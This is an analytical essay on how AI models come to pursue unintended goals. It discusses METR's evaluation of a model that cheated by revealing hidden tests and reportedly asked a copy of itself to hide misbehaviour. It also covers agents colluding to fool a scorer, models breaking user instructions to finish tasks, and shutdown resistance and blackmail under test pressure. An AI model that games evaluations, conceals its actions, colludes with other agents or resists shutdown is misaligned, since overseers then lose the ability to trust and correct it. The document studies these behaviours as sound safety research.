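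The coin agent had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from it, because going right had always been the way to the coin. Gao's models had a reward that was only an approximation. More recent work has looked at what language models do when the reward contains a loophole. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with different kinds of loophole, involving a proxy measure, tampering with the reward, self-evaluation, and rules that a model can follow in some contexts and not others. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes, though nobody told them to.

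By the designers' standard, the models pursued the wrong goal competently. They did what training rewarded, so they didn't need to confuse a means with an end or run short of computation. The results show that models can learn to use a loophole without a hint. Because the designers put the loopholes there on purpose, the results don't show how many loopholes ordinary training contains.

### How long a task can a cheating model complete?

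METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, encountered this behaviour in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon difficult to estimate by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases the model found ways to reveal hidden tests or the expected answer.

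The estimate depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The interval's upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is that wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It thinks the model's abilities on software and research tasks are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

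METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, so a model that finds a forbidden way to pass a test gets the same mark as one that can't write the program. Their faults are very different, because the second model lacks skill, while finding hidden tests may take a good deal of it.

The cheating looks like the pursuit of a high score instead of the task, but other explanations need to be ruled out. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If the instructions are vague, a model may assume that any method that passes the tests is acceptable. That explanation works less well when a model hides what it did. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which it would have no reason to do if it considered the behaviour acceptable. These incidents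 are also harder to attribute to random error, since concealment has an obvious use. METR doesn't claim that they reveal a single lasting goal.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It observed the model's cheating directly, but relied on OpenAI's reports of what the model did inside the company.

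METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch a systematic attempt to gain power. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well is also useful to a system with bad goals.

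METR turned its attention to motives again after an incident involving OpenAI agents in July 2026. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked together for days to trick their evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. They may have wanted a passing score as a means to something else, or training may have made them value it for its own sake. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

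### Breaking instructions to finish a task

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether language models try to stay in operation or acquire resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, even when this means violating a user's instructions. Its seven tasks resemble the work of a remote assistant. Ten models attempted every version of each task three times, for 1,680 runs.

Some models broke instructions to complete the task, but this was relatively rare. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks for 84.9%. If the cases had been spread evenly, these shares would have been 20% and about 43%, so the behaviour must depend heavily on the model and the situation. These results are compatible with the convergence thesis, which allows for agents that also care about following instructions, but they count against predicting a model's behaviour from the thesis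 alone.

A model that ignores an instruction in order to finish a job has part of the right goal, because the user wanted the job finished and the instruction followed. *Instrumental Choices* concludes that such behaviour need not involve strategic planning against human interests. A model might lose track of an instruction during a long task, although one would expect that kind of mistake to hinder the task about as often as it helped.

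Three attempts per version are also too few to find rare behaviour in any one case. If a model breaks an instruction in 10% of runs, three runs will miss it about 73% of the time. The total of 1,680 makes the overall results more reliable, but an operator who plans to run one task a million times needs to know about much rarer events.

### Tests that invite the answer

Other experiments on self-preservation have produced more dramatic behaviour, but researchers designed many of them to provoke it. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), they removed every ethically acceptable way out, told the model that it was about to be shut down, or presented its goal in a way that pushed it towards a particular response. Anthropic had not seen the behaviour from its own blackmail experiment in practice. The review still describes the tendency as genuine. That seems right if it means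 that models can behave this way under pressure, but a test with only one way to succeed can't show how often a model would choose it if there were alternatives.

The model may also be role-playing. Language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a prompt that describes a threatened AI with a secret plan available may lead a model to continue such a story. If so, its behaviour should change when researchers keep the same incentives but describe the situation as ordinary office work. Role-play would matter to a theory of the model's goals, but perhaps less to the model's owner, because a model with real email access that plays a blackmailer can do the same damage as one that intends blackmail.

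The research group Palisade has suggested that training may be partly responsible for resistance to shutdown. When a model is trained on mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning, its reward often depends mainly on a correct final answer. Staying on until it has the answer would then be useful on nearly every problem. This could teach the model to get round obstacles in general, and it might treat a shutdown order as one of them. It could also teach the model to value staying on for its own sake. Both kinds of model would resist an order that arrived in the middle of a task, so an experiment that tests only that situation can't show whether a model resists in order to finish the task or because it values staying on in itself.

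Everitt and colleagues list *instrumental devaluation* among psychology's tests of goal-directed behaviour. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill. If the animal presses only to get the food, it should stop. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by sending the shutdown order after the model has finished its task and has nothing left to gain by staying on. A model that treated staying on purely as a means should comply. If it resisted, it might value staying on for its own sake, or it might be repeating a habit.

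A friend of the woman who kept saving could try to settle that question by asking about her plans, but asking a model may be less helpful. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly gave Sonnet 4 the same two-option question about being disconnected, its answer changed almost every time. They chose this example because it was one of the most variable in their data, so answers to other questions may be steadier.
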